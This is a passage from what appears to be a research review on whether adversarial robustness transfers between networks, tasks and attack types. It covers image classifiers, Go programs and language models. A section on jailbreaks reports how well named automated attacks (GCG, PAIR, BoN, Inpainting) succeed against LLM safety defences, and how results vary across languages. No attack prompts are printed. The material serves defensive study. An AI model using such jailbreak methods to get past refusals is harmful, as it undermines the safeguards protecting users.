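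Nanda and colleagues found similar convergence between ResNets and VGG networks, an older convolutional design without a ResNet's shortcut connections. But when they trained the same architecture with three forms of adversarial training (PGD, TRADES and MART), the networks had similar robust accuracy, while their STIR scores were only about 0.5, except possibly for the PGD and TRADES pair. The training method may therefore matter as much as the robustness it produces. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) compared networks trained with the same three methods by the input changes they are most sensitive to. The robust networks differed strongly from conventional ones and, to a lesser extent, from one another.

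### The 2025 re-test

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the modified hypothesis on more datasets and with more measures. They compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, four on ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), and seven on CIFAR-10. The networks were trained either without attacks or against ℓ2 attacks with budgets of up to 3 (up to 1 on CIFAR-10), and they compared only networks trained with the same budget.

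Besides CKA, they used three measures of similarity between features. Procrustes distance rotates one network's features to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains. Jaccard similarity finds each picture's ten nearest neighbours in each network's features and divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on either. If five neighbours are on both lists, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. Representation topology divergence compares the overall shape of the two sets of features, such as their clusters and holes.

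On ImageNet, similarity increased with robustness on all four measures, so the original finding did not depend on using CKA. On ordinary pictures from ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only Jaccard similarity was significantly related to robustness. ImageNet100 networks were very similar at every level of robustness, unlike CIFAR-10 networks. On inverted pictures, similarity increased with robustness for all three datasets.

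The inconsistency between datasets is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears. Four architectures give only six pairs at each level of robustness on ImageNet100, which makes a trend hard to detect. Several of the CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, and there is less reason to expect networks to converge when they have not learned the task well. Without adversarial training, the two Wide ResNets and the ResNeXt had 81% to 83% clean accuracy, compared with about 95% for the conventional network on RobustBench.

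The results for predictions are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Interchangeable robust networks would give the same labels, but agreement on ordinary pictures fell as robustness increased. Lower accuracy is one obvious cause, because two networks that are both wrong can give different wrong labels. Adversarial training with a budget of 3 lowered clean accuracy from 69.8% to 53.1% for a ResNet-18 and from 77.9% to 69.7% for the largest Wide ResNet. Because the gap between their accuracies widened, the highest possible agreement between these two networks fell from about 92% to 83%.

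Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement between the networks was well below the highest value their accuracies allow, so accuracy alone doesn't explain how much they disagreed. Agreement did rise as a share of the range between the lowest and highest values allowed, but the group gives this little weight because the lowest value assumes an implausible pattern of errors. The results rule out convergence to identical predictions, but they don't show that robust networks become less alike.

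The disagreement seems to arise in the last layer. Two networks had more similar features on the pictures they labelled differently, according to the three measures that compare whole sets of features, though Klabunde and colleagues had expected the opposite. Jaccard similarity was lower on those pictures, but by less than one neighbour in ten. The group then replaced the last layers of the most robust ImageNet networks with new ones trained on the frozen features. These networks agreed with one another more than the originals did, and more than conventional networks did, except in pairs that included the weak ResNet-18.

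Robust networks differ most in their last layer, which anyone reusing a network on new labels replaces anyway. This helps explain why frozen features transfer as well as they do. But the new layers in this experiment also lost some clean and robust accuracy, so agreement between networks is not a sign that either is robust.

### Shared weaknesses

Researchers can also compare networks by testing whether attacks on one transfer to another, since a change that misleads both has probably altered features that both use. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 ImageNet classifiers this way and found that architecture affected similarity more than starting weights or training settings did.

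In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) varied the robustness of the source network, a ResNet50. They altered pictures so that the ResNet50's features for each one nearly matched its features for a different picture, then measured how closely another network's features for the two pictures matched. The columns give the ℓ2 budget used in the ResNet50's adversarial training, and the scores are cosine similarities, where 1 is a perfect match.

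| Other network | None | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| NASNetLarge | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| ViT | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

None of these other networks had adversarial training. A slightly robust ResNet50 had more in common with each of them, including the transformers, than a conventional ResNet50 did. The overlap shrank again with stronger adversarial training, probably because a very robust network does not use many of the features that conventional networks use. A highly robust source may therefore be quite unlike the conventional network meant to benefit from it. But attacks on adversarially trained targets became more successful as the source became more robust. All the source networks were ResNet50s, so the pattern may differ for other architectures.

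Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers, and measured how well attacks transferred from eight source models to 16 larger targets. Half the sources and half the targets had adversarial training. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the attacked pictures, so lower numbers mean more successful attacks.

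| Source of the attack | Robust targets | Conventional targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Conventional | 48.1% | 32.9% |

The attack budget was 16/255, eight times the budget used in training. A direct attack at 5/255 already left every robust model with less than 13% accuracy, so these models have little robustness at 16/255. Large changes can also make a picture harder for any classifier to recognize. But that damage alone would not explain why using a robust source model instead of a conventional one lowered accuracy by 35 points on robust targets and by only six on conventional ones. Robust models therefore do seem to share weaknesses.

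A smaller perturbation budget gives a better idea of how much robust networks share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested four robust classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, at a budget of 4/255. Direct attacks succeeded on 14% to 42% of images. Adversarial examples made for one of the other classifiers succeeded on an average of 5.8%, a little under a fifth of the direct rate. The highest share, 32%, was from one transformer to the other, and both came from the same training study. Most of each classifier's weaknesses at this budget are therefore specific to that classifier.

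The study also mapped which parts of a picture each classifier is sensitive to. For every colour value, a map records whether a small increase would noticeably raise the loss, noticeably lower it or do neither. Maps of different conventional classifiers were almost unrelated, with cosine similarities near zero. Maps of robust classifiers had positive cosine similarities, even between architectures, and concentrated on the object in the picture.

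The researchers found the same pattern in three robust versions of CLIP's image encoder, attached to the same language model. Because these encoders share an architecture and began from CLIP's weights, the comparison shows the effect of the training objective, not whether different architectures converge. Adversarial examples made with FARE succeeded against Sim-CLIP, which also trains without labels, about 90% as often as direct attacks did. Examples transferred between TeCoA, which trains on class names, and either of the other encoders succeeded about half as often as direct attacks.

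Input cleaners appeared to share even more weaknesses. Adversarial examples made through one diffusion purifier succeeded against eight other cleaners 58% to 96% of the time. Part of this shared weakness may come from the conventional classifier that all the cleaners protected. The classifier cannot account for all of it, because examples made through a simple blurring filter succeeded against four of the five diffusion purifiers at most 13% of the time.

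### Similarity as a result of robustness

If adversarial training makes networks alike, researchers cannot assume that the similarity they measure after a transfer of robustness was necessary for the transfer. Suppose a transformer gains robustness from a ResNet, and the two networks then have similar features. They may have been similar enough beforehand for the transfer to work, or the transfer may have made them similar. These explanations are especially hard to tell apart when the transfer uses distillation with gradient matching, because this method trains the student to respond to changes in a picture as the teacher does.

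For the same reason, comparing robust networks with each other cannot show that transfer is independent of similarity. A robust ResNet and a robust transformer have different architectures, but they are not dissimilar networks if their features have converged. The strong claim concerns how similar the source and target are before the transfer.

Convergence among robust networks would fit well with the claim that robustness is relative to a task. If only one set of features works well for a given dataset and attacker, robust networks would resemble each other because they all learned that set. Robustness would then be easier to transfer between architectures on the same task, but the features might still be useless on another.

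Another possible explanation is that networks trained on the same data become alike with or without adversarial training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews many findings of similar features in networks with different starting weights, architectures and training objectives. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how widely other models share each model's features. Common features appeared across many designs, but the training data made a clear difference. Among four models that differed only in their training data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on the most varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

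Measurement problems weaken some of this evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the width and depth of networks inflate similarity scores. After a correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of features disappeared, but networks still tended to agree on which pictures are close neighbours. Jaccard similarity measures this agreement, and it was the only measure that rose with robustness on ordinary pictures from all three of Klabunde and colleagues' datasets. They did not correct their scores for width and depth, but they used mostly the same architectures at every level of robustness, so these factors could have inflated the scores without creating the trend.

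Shared training data can explain why conventional networks already look so similar on ordinary pictures, but not why similarity on inverted pictures rises with robustness when the data stay the same. Most likely, shared data make networks partly alike and adversarial training makes them more so. How much each contributes is unknown, because most experiments vary the networks' robustness but not their data.

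Varying both the training method and the training data would distinguish the two explanations. If robust networks trained on unrelated pictures were more alike than conventional networks trained on the same pictures, adversarial training would be the main cause of the similarity. If robust networks were alike only when they shared their data, the data would be the main cause. The experiment should also use several adversarial training methods that produce equal robust accuracy, to separate the effect of robustness from that of a particular method. The closest existing test is Nanda and colleagues' comparison of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training substantially raised the networks' STIR scores in every layer, which supports the modified hypothesis, but the two datasets are similar, since both consist of small photographs of everyday things.

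## Robustness to kinds of attack not trained on

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of attack, and most evaluations test it against the same kind. A network can carry its robustness to new tasks without resisting attacks it wasn't trained on, or the other way round. The robot-policy updates taken from Xu and colleagues' defence worked on new tasks but failed almost completely against a stronger patch attack. Conversely, a classifier of black-and-white digits might withstand noise, blur and small rotations, because the digits look so different from one another, and still have no features that help it read X-rays.

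### Attackers that require opposite defences

On some tasks, robustness to one attacker rules out robustness to another. Suppose each input has one strong coordinate equal to the label y (+1 or −1) and 1,000 weak coordinates equal to 0.01y. An ℓ∞ attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.02. An ℓ1 attacker may divide a total change of 2 among the coordinates in any way.

A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate withstands the ℓ∞ attacker, who can lower it only from 1 to 0.98, but fails against the ℓ1 attacker, who can use the whole budget on that coordinate and turn 1 into −1. The reverse is true of a classifier that sums the weak coordinates. For a positive input their sum is 10, which the ℓ1 attacker can reduce only to 8 but the ℓ∞ attacker can reduce to −10.

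No classification rule can resist both attackers. The ℓ∞ attacker can turn the positive input into a point whose strong coordinate is 1 and whose weak coordinates are all −0.01. The ℓ1 attacker can turn the negative input into the same point, so any label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two inputs.

For any linear classifier with weights w, an attacker with budget ε can lower the score of the correct class by at most

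$$\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\ \text{(ℓ∞ attack)},\qquad \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2\ \text{(ℓ2 attack)},\qquad \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_\infty\ \text{(ℓ1 attack)}$$

Training against ℓ∞ attacks favours putting weight on a few strong coordinates, while training against ℓ1 attacks favours spreading it over many. Training against ℓ2 attacks falls between the two.

### The unforeseen attack robustness score

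Image networks show a milder form of this conflict. In May 2019, researchers ran 32 attacks of five types against adversarially trained classifiers for 100 ImageNet classes. Robustness to one type did not always help against another, and sometimes it hurt. The result also depended on how much the attacks changed the image, so testing only one size of change could be misleading.

Later that year, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned this kind of test into a benchmark. They trained 48 networks against eight attacks and scored each network M against each attack A with

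$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack at one of six sizes ε_k. ATA is the best accuracy the group achieved at that size by adversarial training against the same attack. A UAR near 100 means the network does about as well as one whose developers knew the attack in advance. OpenAI, where two of the researchers worked, called this a challenging objective. UAR resembles the share of the gap closed, but it does not subtract the accuracy of an undefended network, so even a conventionally trained network scores above zero.

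The last column averages UAR over six attacks that none of the networks in the table was trained on: ℓ1 changes, warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, fog, snow and patterned noise.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | Average UAR, unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
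| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255, and ℓ2, 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training improved robustness to attacks it did not include. The best ℓ2 network scored about 51 out of 100 against these unforeseen attacks, compared with 14.0 for the undefended network. But increasing the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 raised the score against ℓ∞ attacks by 16 points and lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by more than ten, so an evaluator who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would have preferred the network that generalised worse.

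Lower clean accuracy explains only part of that drop, since the ℓ2 network with 68.3% clean accuracy scored nearly 19 points higher on unforeseen attacks than the ℓ∞ network with 70.8%. The advantage of ℓ2 training is consistent with the linear example, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in deep networks. Training against both attacks took twice the compute of ℓ2 training, with almost no further gain.

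### Newer image benchmarks

In a 2023 revision of the same paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced UAR with a simpler score, UA2, which is a network's average accuracy under eight attacks on the full ImageNet. Developers may not use any of these attacks in training. The ℓ∞ column below gives accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ accuracy | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
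| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against ℓ2 (5) | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against ℓ∞ (4/255) | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large set of unlabelled images, had the highest UA2 without any adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large beat both adversarially trained ResNets on unforeseen attacks, even though the ℓ∞ attack fooled it on every image. A model can therefore score relatively well on other attacks without resisting ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training still helps when the architecture stays the same. A conventionally trained ConvNeXt of about the same size as the robust one in the table scored 9.7%, less than half the robust model's score.

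Each network's accuracy varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The robust ConvNeXt kept 39.0% accuracy under the JPEG attack and 2.5% under one that overlays coloured polygons, while DINOv2 kept 14.3% and 46.2%, respectively. Overall accuracy was low, with even the best network failing on almost three quarters of the attacked pictures.

Combining adversarial training with PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures, raised UA2 on CIFAR-10 from 37.3% to 45.1% at a training budget of 4/255. Kaufmann and colleagues also report an increase from 21.4% to 51.1% for a method that learns what noise to train on. That comparison seems too generous, because ordinary ℓ2 training of the same architecture scores 45.8% elsewhere in the paper, which would leave a gain of about five points.

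*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) is the broadest recent test, covering 40 pretrained networks and six small datasets. It fine-tuned every network against ℓ∞ attacks alone, then measured accuracy on clean images, under AutoAttack with ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets, and under common corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks with conventional pretraining on large labelled datasets often did best. Robustly pretrained networks did better only when there was little compute for fine-tuning.

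*Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that researchers poorly understand when robustness should extend to unforeseen attacks. In practice, stronger regularisation improves robustness to such attacks but lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

### Go programs with different training and architectures

The board game Go can test robustness to new attacks while the task and the attacker's options stay fixed. An attacker may make any legal move, so a new strategy is a new attack within the same threat model. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, yet earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. People easily learn to recognise this danger.

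Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added hand-made positions based on the attack to the program's training, at first in 0.08% of the games it played against itself and later in a few tenths of a percent.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained the program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program. In each round, 18% of the program's training games were against the adversary.
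- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it from scratch on games it played against itself.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. These adversaries could query the program's network but not see its weights. The table gives their win rates and the number of search steps the defended program used per move. More search makes the program play better.

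| Defended program | Adversary | Search steps | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New strategy without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
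| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |
| Vision transformer | Original adversary, unchanged | 512 | 2.5% |

The defences worked against the attacks used in training. After training on hand-made positions, KataGo never lost to the original adversary, and after nine rounds of training against adversaries, the program usually beat all the earlier ones. But it hadn't learned to defend against ring attacks in general. Each new attack differed from the last in details such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human defender. Training the separate adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the nine-round program.

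The defences did make attacks harder. The separate adversary won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won almost every game against the undefended program at 4,096 steps. A defender with enough computing power can therefore get partial protection.

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which process small neighbourhoods, might learn a local rule for judging groups of stones that fails on large rings. But the transformer had the same kind of weakness, even though it was not built around such neighbourhoods, shared no weights with KataGo and was not trained on its games. Convolution is therefore not the cause. Go itself does not make the weakness unavoidable either, because human players can avoid it.

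Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that plays only against opponents that play as it does may never encounter a position that exposes a misjudgement they share. If so, the task and training method together can produce the same weakness in independently trained networks. Neither changing the architecture nor copying features from another network trained the same way would then remove it. The experiment doesn't confirm this explanation, since every program in it learned by self-play. A strong program trained against varied opponents would be a better test.

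The programs shared a broad kind of mistake, but an attacker had to train again to exploit it reliably, since the unchanged adversary succeeded only 2.5% of the time.

### Scale and transfer in text classifiers

There is no standard distance that defines a small change to a text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided this problem by allowing the attacker only to add a short string to the text. They turned language models of 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, then adversarially trained them. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

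Training against a strong attack also protected models of every size against a weaker one that adds a random string in the same place. The weaker attack's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the stronger one's, so larger models had no particular advantage. Training against random strings instead reduced the strong attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models less.

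Howe and colleagues found that larger models coped better with an attack slightly different from the one they had trained on. The models had trained with strings at the end of the text. When the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. Moving the string to the beginning was a larger change, and no model reliably resisted it, although the group ran that test only once because of its cost.

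### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on 100 harmful requests. The table gives success rates for four automated attacks on Llama3-8B. In the last column, a request counts as lost if any attack succeeded, including simply repeating the request.

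| Defence | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's original training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainting prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT is adversarial training that alters the numbers representing a prompt's words rather than the words themselves. It greatly reduced the success of three of the four attacks despite using none of them in training, which is real generalisation. But a short list of attacks can be misleading, because without the Inpainting column CAT would look like a nearly complete defence.

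Hu and colleagues explain the failure by separating two sources of error. Adversarial training searches thoroughly around each training prompt, but the training set contains few of the ways in which people can phrase a harmful request. A fluent prompt that is far from every training prompt may therefore still succeed as an attack. Their method, DAT, applies CAT to a much more varied set of prompts generated by a second language model.

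DAT cut the success rate for any attack to 36% on Llama3-8B and to 18% on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, where CAT left it at 93%. However, the same technique generated both DAT's training prompts and the Inpainting attack, so Inpainting was a new kind of attack for the earlier defences but not for DAT. These figures therefore show that training on more kinds of prompt helps, but not that DAT resists an unforeseen kind. The model trained on Inpainting prompts without CAT supports this reading, because it resisted Inpainting but failed against BoN. DAT also lowered Llama3-8B's score on a test of answering harmless requests from 66.0% to 46.4%, about as large a drop as CAT caused.

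Other results from 2026 look more favourable. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts selected parts of a model, rejected an average of 96.58% of attacks after training on three kinds of harmful prompt, and 96.44% after training only on plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Adding jailbreaks to the training made almost no difference, so the method seems to strengthen refusal in general. However, it wrongly refused about 10% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, and the average rejection rate can be high even if one kind of attack still works. *CHASE* (2026) reports that training against prompts found by a freely exploring attacker model gave broader robustness than training against fixed templates, which fits Hu and colleagues' emphasis on variety.

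Whether a larger chatbot is harder to attack depends on the attack. According to *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), the GCG attack took 19.8 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5-billion version, but another attack, JailBroken, took only 2.7 times as much. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each attempt should take roughly 14 times as much computation. If so, JailBroken needed fewer attempts against the larger model. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found a similar split among small models, where two attacks that use meaningful text tended to succeed more often on the larger ones, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.50. The researchers suggest that larger models understand such prompts better and so follow them more readily.

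### Other languages

Translating a request changes nearly all of the input but keeps the meaning. Refusal of plain harmful requests transfers well between languages. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes an edit to a model's weights based on how the model represents harmful and harmless prompts. On a small Llama model, an edit derived from English raised the refusal rate for Arabic requests from 71.8% to 86.7%, slightly above the 84.7% reached with an edit derived from Arabic. The strength of transfer varied between models.

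*AnchorRep* (2026) also derives its defence from English. It tested two models on 100 harmful requests in English, Spanish and Chinese, with every answer judged by hand. Before the defence was applied, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 12% of the Spanish requests, and the defence closed that gap. Llama-3-8B already refused such requests, so there was little to improve. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that safety training in 43 languages carried over to 16 others.

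Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages and found that the success of both attacks and defences depended on the language. In widely used languages, models were safer on plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A developer who tested only plain requests would therefore misjudge which languages are most vulnerable to jailbreaks.

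## Experiments that would separate a property of the network from a property of the task

Most experiments on robustness transfer change several things at once. When Chan and colleagues used a network trained on handwritten digits to teach a classifier of photographs, the two networks differed in their training images, labels, architecture and starting weights. If such a transfer fails, we can't tell which difference was responsible, and even if it succeeds, the gain may have nothing to do with the teacher's robustness.

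### Four hypotheses

At least four hypotheses could explain why a target becomes more robust after a transfer:

- Robustness is portable. The source has something that would help any other network on any other task, as the strong claim holds.
- Robustness is bound to the task. The source has features that suit its own pictures, labels and attacker, and they help only where the target's task needs the same features.
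- Robustness is portable only between networks with shared starting weights, because only then do the same weights do the same job in both.
- The apparent transfer is ordinary regularisation. Training with any source, robust or not, smooths the target or stops it from fitting accidental details.

Suppose the source and target have everything in common, and a transfer closes part of the gap to adversarial training. An experimenter then changes one thing at a time. In the table, "gain" means the share of that gap closed.

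| Change | Portable | Bound to the task | Shared starting weights | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Same gain | Smaller gain | Same gain | Same gain |
| Labels | Same gain | Smaller gain if the new labels need other features | Same gain | Same gain |
| Architecture | Same gain | Same gain | No gain | Same gain |
| Starting weights | Same gain | Same gain | No gain | Same gain |
| Attack | Gain only if the source resists the new attack | Smaller gain if the new attack calls for other features | Gain only if the source resists the new attack | Small gains against many weak attacks |
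| Non-robust source | No gain | No gain | No gain | Same gain |

Portability and regularisation predict the same results when the domain, labels, architecture or starting weights change. An experimenter who found the same gain in every case could therefore mistake regularisation for portable robustness, unless the experiment also included a non-robust source.

Networks with different architectures cannot have the same starting weights, so a test of whether shared starting weights matter has to keep the architecture fixed. More than one of the hypotheses can be partly true. For instance, a transfer might need both similar tasks and shared starting weights, and some of its gain might come from regularisation.

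### Measuring the distance between tasks

The experiment needs a measure of how far apart two tasks are. FID compares only images, so it gives a distance of zero between two tasks with the same images and different labels. It also failed to predict how much robustness remained on PACS, and Alhamoud and colleagues called for a better measure.

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, proposed one that includes the labels. *Generating Synthetic Datasets by Interpolating along Generalized Geodesics* (2023) writes the distance between datasets P and Q as

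$$d^2(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\int\left(\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2+W_2^2(\alpha_y,\alpha_{y'})\right)d\pi(z,z')$$

Here π is a plan that pairs each labelled picture z = (x, y) in one dataset with labelled pictures z′ = (x′, y′) in the other. The formula uses two squared distances for each pairing, one between the pictures and one between their classes. For the class distance, $\alpha_y$ is the collection of all pictures labelled y, and $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance the pictures in one collection must move to turn it into the other. The formula therefore compares classes by the pictures they contain, not by their names.

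In the two-coordinate example, the inputs are the same four points whether the label is the sign of x₁ or the sign of x₂, so no input has to move and the whole distance comes from the second cost. The class with positive x₁ contains (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the class with positive x₂ contains (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). Turning the first class into the second leaves (1, 0.1) in place and moves (1, −0.1) to (−1, 0.1), a squared distance of 2² + 0.2² = 4.04. The average over the two points is 2.02. Every other pair of classes has the same cost, so the distance between the tasks is √2.02, or about 1.42.

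Alvarez-Melis and Fusi found that their dataset distance strongly predicted success in ordinary transfer learning across several domains and types of data. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) introduces a faster version, which turns each labelled example into a single number and compares the resulting one-dimensional distributions. It needs no trained network, works when the datasets share no classes, and takes time roughly proportional to the number of examples. It also correlated with transfer performance on handwritten characters, texts and parts of Tiny-ImageNet.

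All of these tests concerned ordinary accuracy, and the distance does not depend on the attacker. In the two-coordinate example, cutting the attacker's budget from 0.2 to 0.05 leaves the distance at 1.42, even though both tasks then allow perfect robust accuracy. The distance is also the same in both directions, whereas transfer may work better one way than the other. For each pair of tasks, an experimenter should therefore also record the distance between the pictures alone and the sensitivity of the source's features on the target's pictures, which Nern and colleagues used.

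The experimenter should measure the distance between models before any adversarial training, because that training can itself make them more alike. Architecture and starting weights are also worth recording separately, because the similarity measures that Klabunde and colleagues compared sometimes gave conflicting results.

### A crossed experiment

A crossed experiment combines every source with every target, so that domain distance and model distance vary independently. It could run as follows:

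1. Choose five image tasks with equal numbers of classes, such as photographs of objects, the same photographs at high contrast, house numbers, satellite pictures and tissue images. Resize all the pictures to the same dimensions, so that a given budget allows the same changes everywhere, and measure the distance between each pair of tasks.
2. Choose three networks: a ResNet, a second ResNet of the same design with different starting weights, and a vision transformer. Measure the distance between each pair.
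3. Train each network on each task, once ordinarily and once adversarially. These 30 models supply R₀ and R_A for all 15 targets, and they also serve as the non-robust and robust sources.
4. Pick one medium and use it throughout. Gradient matching as in IGAM is suitable because, unlike a weight update, it works between architectures. Train each target network from its own starting weights.
5. Do this for all 225 combinations of source and target, once with the robust source and once with the non-robust one.
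6. Attack each of the 450 resulting models afresh, with the same budget and the same amount of computation.
7. Run everything three times, with the training pictures in a different order each time.

This comes to 1,350 transfers and 90 reference models, or 1,440 training runs. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also covers 1,440 configurations, so the scale is realistic, at least for small datasets. A well-chosen subset would take less compute. Awad and colleagues had 72 models in their study of attack transfer, and therefore 5,184 possible pairs, but they ran only eight sources against 16 targets, chosen so that they could still compare architectures, training methods and model sizes.

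### The regression

For each combination, let g be the share of the gap closed with the robust source minus the share closed with the non-robust source. Let D be the domain distance and M the model distance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The experimenter then fits

$$g=\beta_0+\beta_D D+\beta_M M+\beta_{DM}\,D\,M+\text{error}$$

The constant β₀ is the net gain when source and target match. The slope β_D is the effect of domain distance when the networks match, and β_M is the effect of model distance when the task is the same. The interaction β_DM is the extra effect when both differ.

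| Hypothesis | β₀ | β_D | β_M | β_DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bound to the task | Positive | Negative | 0 | 0 |
| Shared starting weights | Positive | 0 | Negative | 0 |
| Both similar tasks and shared starting weights needed | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Regularisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is positive because the two losses overlap. Suppose a matched transfer has a net gain of 50 points and either difference alone removes all of it. Adding the two losses would predict a net gain of −50 points when both differences are present, but the actual gain is zero, so the interaction is +50 points. A negative interaction would mean that a transfer survives either difference alone but not both.

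If the gain depends on shared starting weights, it should vanish as soon as the weights differ, instead of shrinking gradually as M grows. The experimenter can check this by replacing M with two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the networks share an architecture and one for whether they share starting weights.

The 225 combinations provide less evidence than 225 independent measurements would, because five tasks have only ten distances between them. Treating them as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty, so the analysis should resample whole tasks and networks. A slope that is not significantly different from zero is poor evidence for portability, since a small or noisy experiment would produce one as well. Before running the experiment, the experimenter should state how large a slope would count against portability, such as ten points, and afterward check whether the data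 rule out a slope that large.

### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. On a nearby task, the target has 2% robust accuracy after ordinary training and 42% after its own adversarial training. Transfer from a robust source raises it from 2% to 30%, which closes 70% of the 40-point gap. Transfer from a non-robust source raises it to 8%, which closes 15%. The net gain from using a robust source is the difference between these shares, 55 percentage points. The experimenter repeats the calculation for a distant task and for a network with different starting weights.

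| Task | Starting weights | Gap closed, robust source | Gap closed, non-robust source | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby (D = 0) | Same (M = 0) | 70% | 15% | 55 points |
| Nearby (D = 0) | Different (M = 1) | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Distant (D = 1) | Same (M = 0) | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| Distant (D = 1) | Different (M = 1) | 25% | 15% | 10 points |

These results give

$$g=55-40D-10M+5DM$$

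Moving to the distant task removes 40 of the 55 points, while changing the starting weights removes only ten, so robustness in this example is mostly tied to the task. A researcher who tested only the distant task with different starting weights, and had no non-robust source for comparison, would report that the transfer closed 25% of the gap. That result might be mistaken for portable robustness, although 15 of the 25 points came from regularisation.

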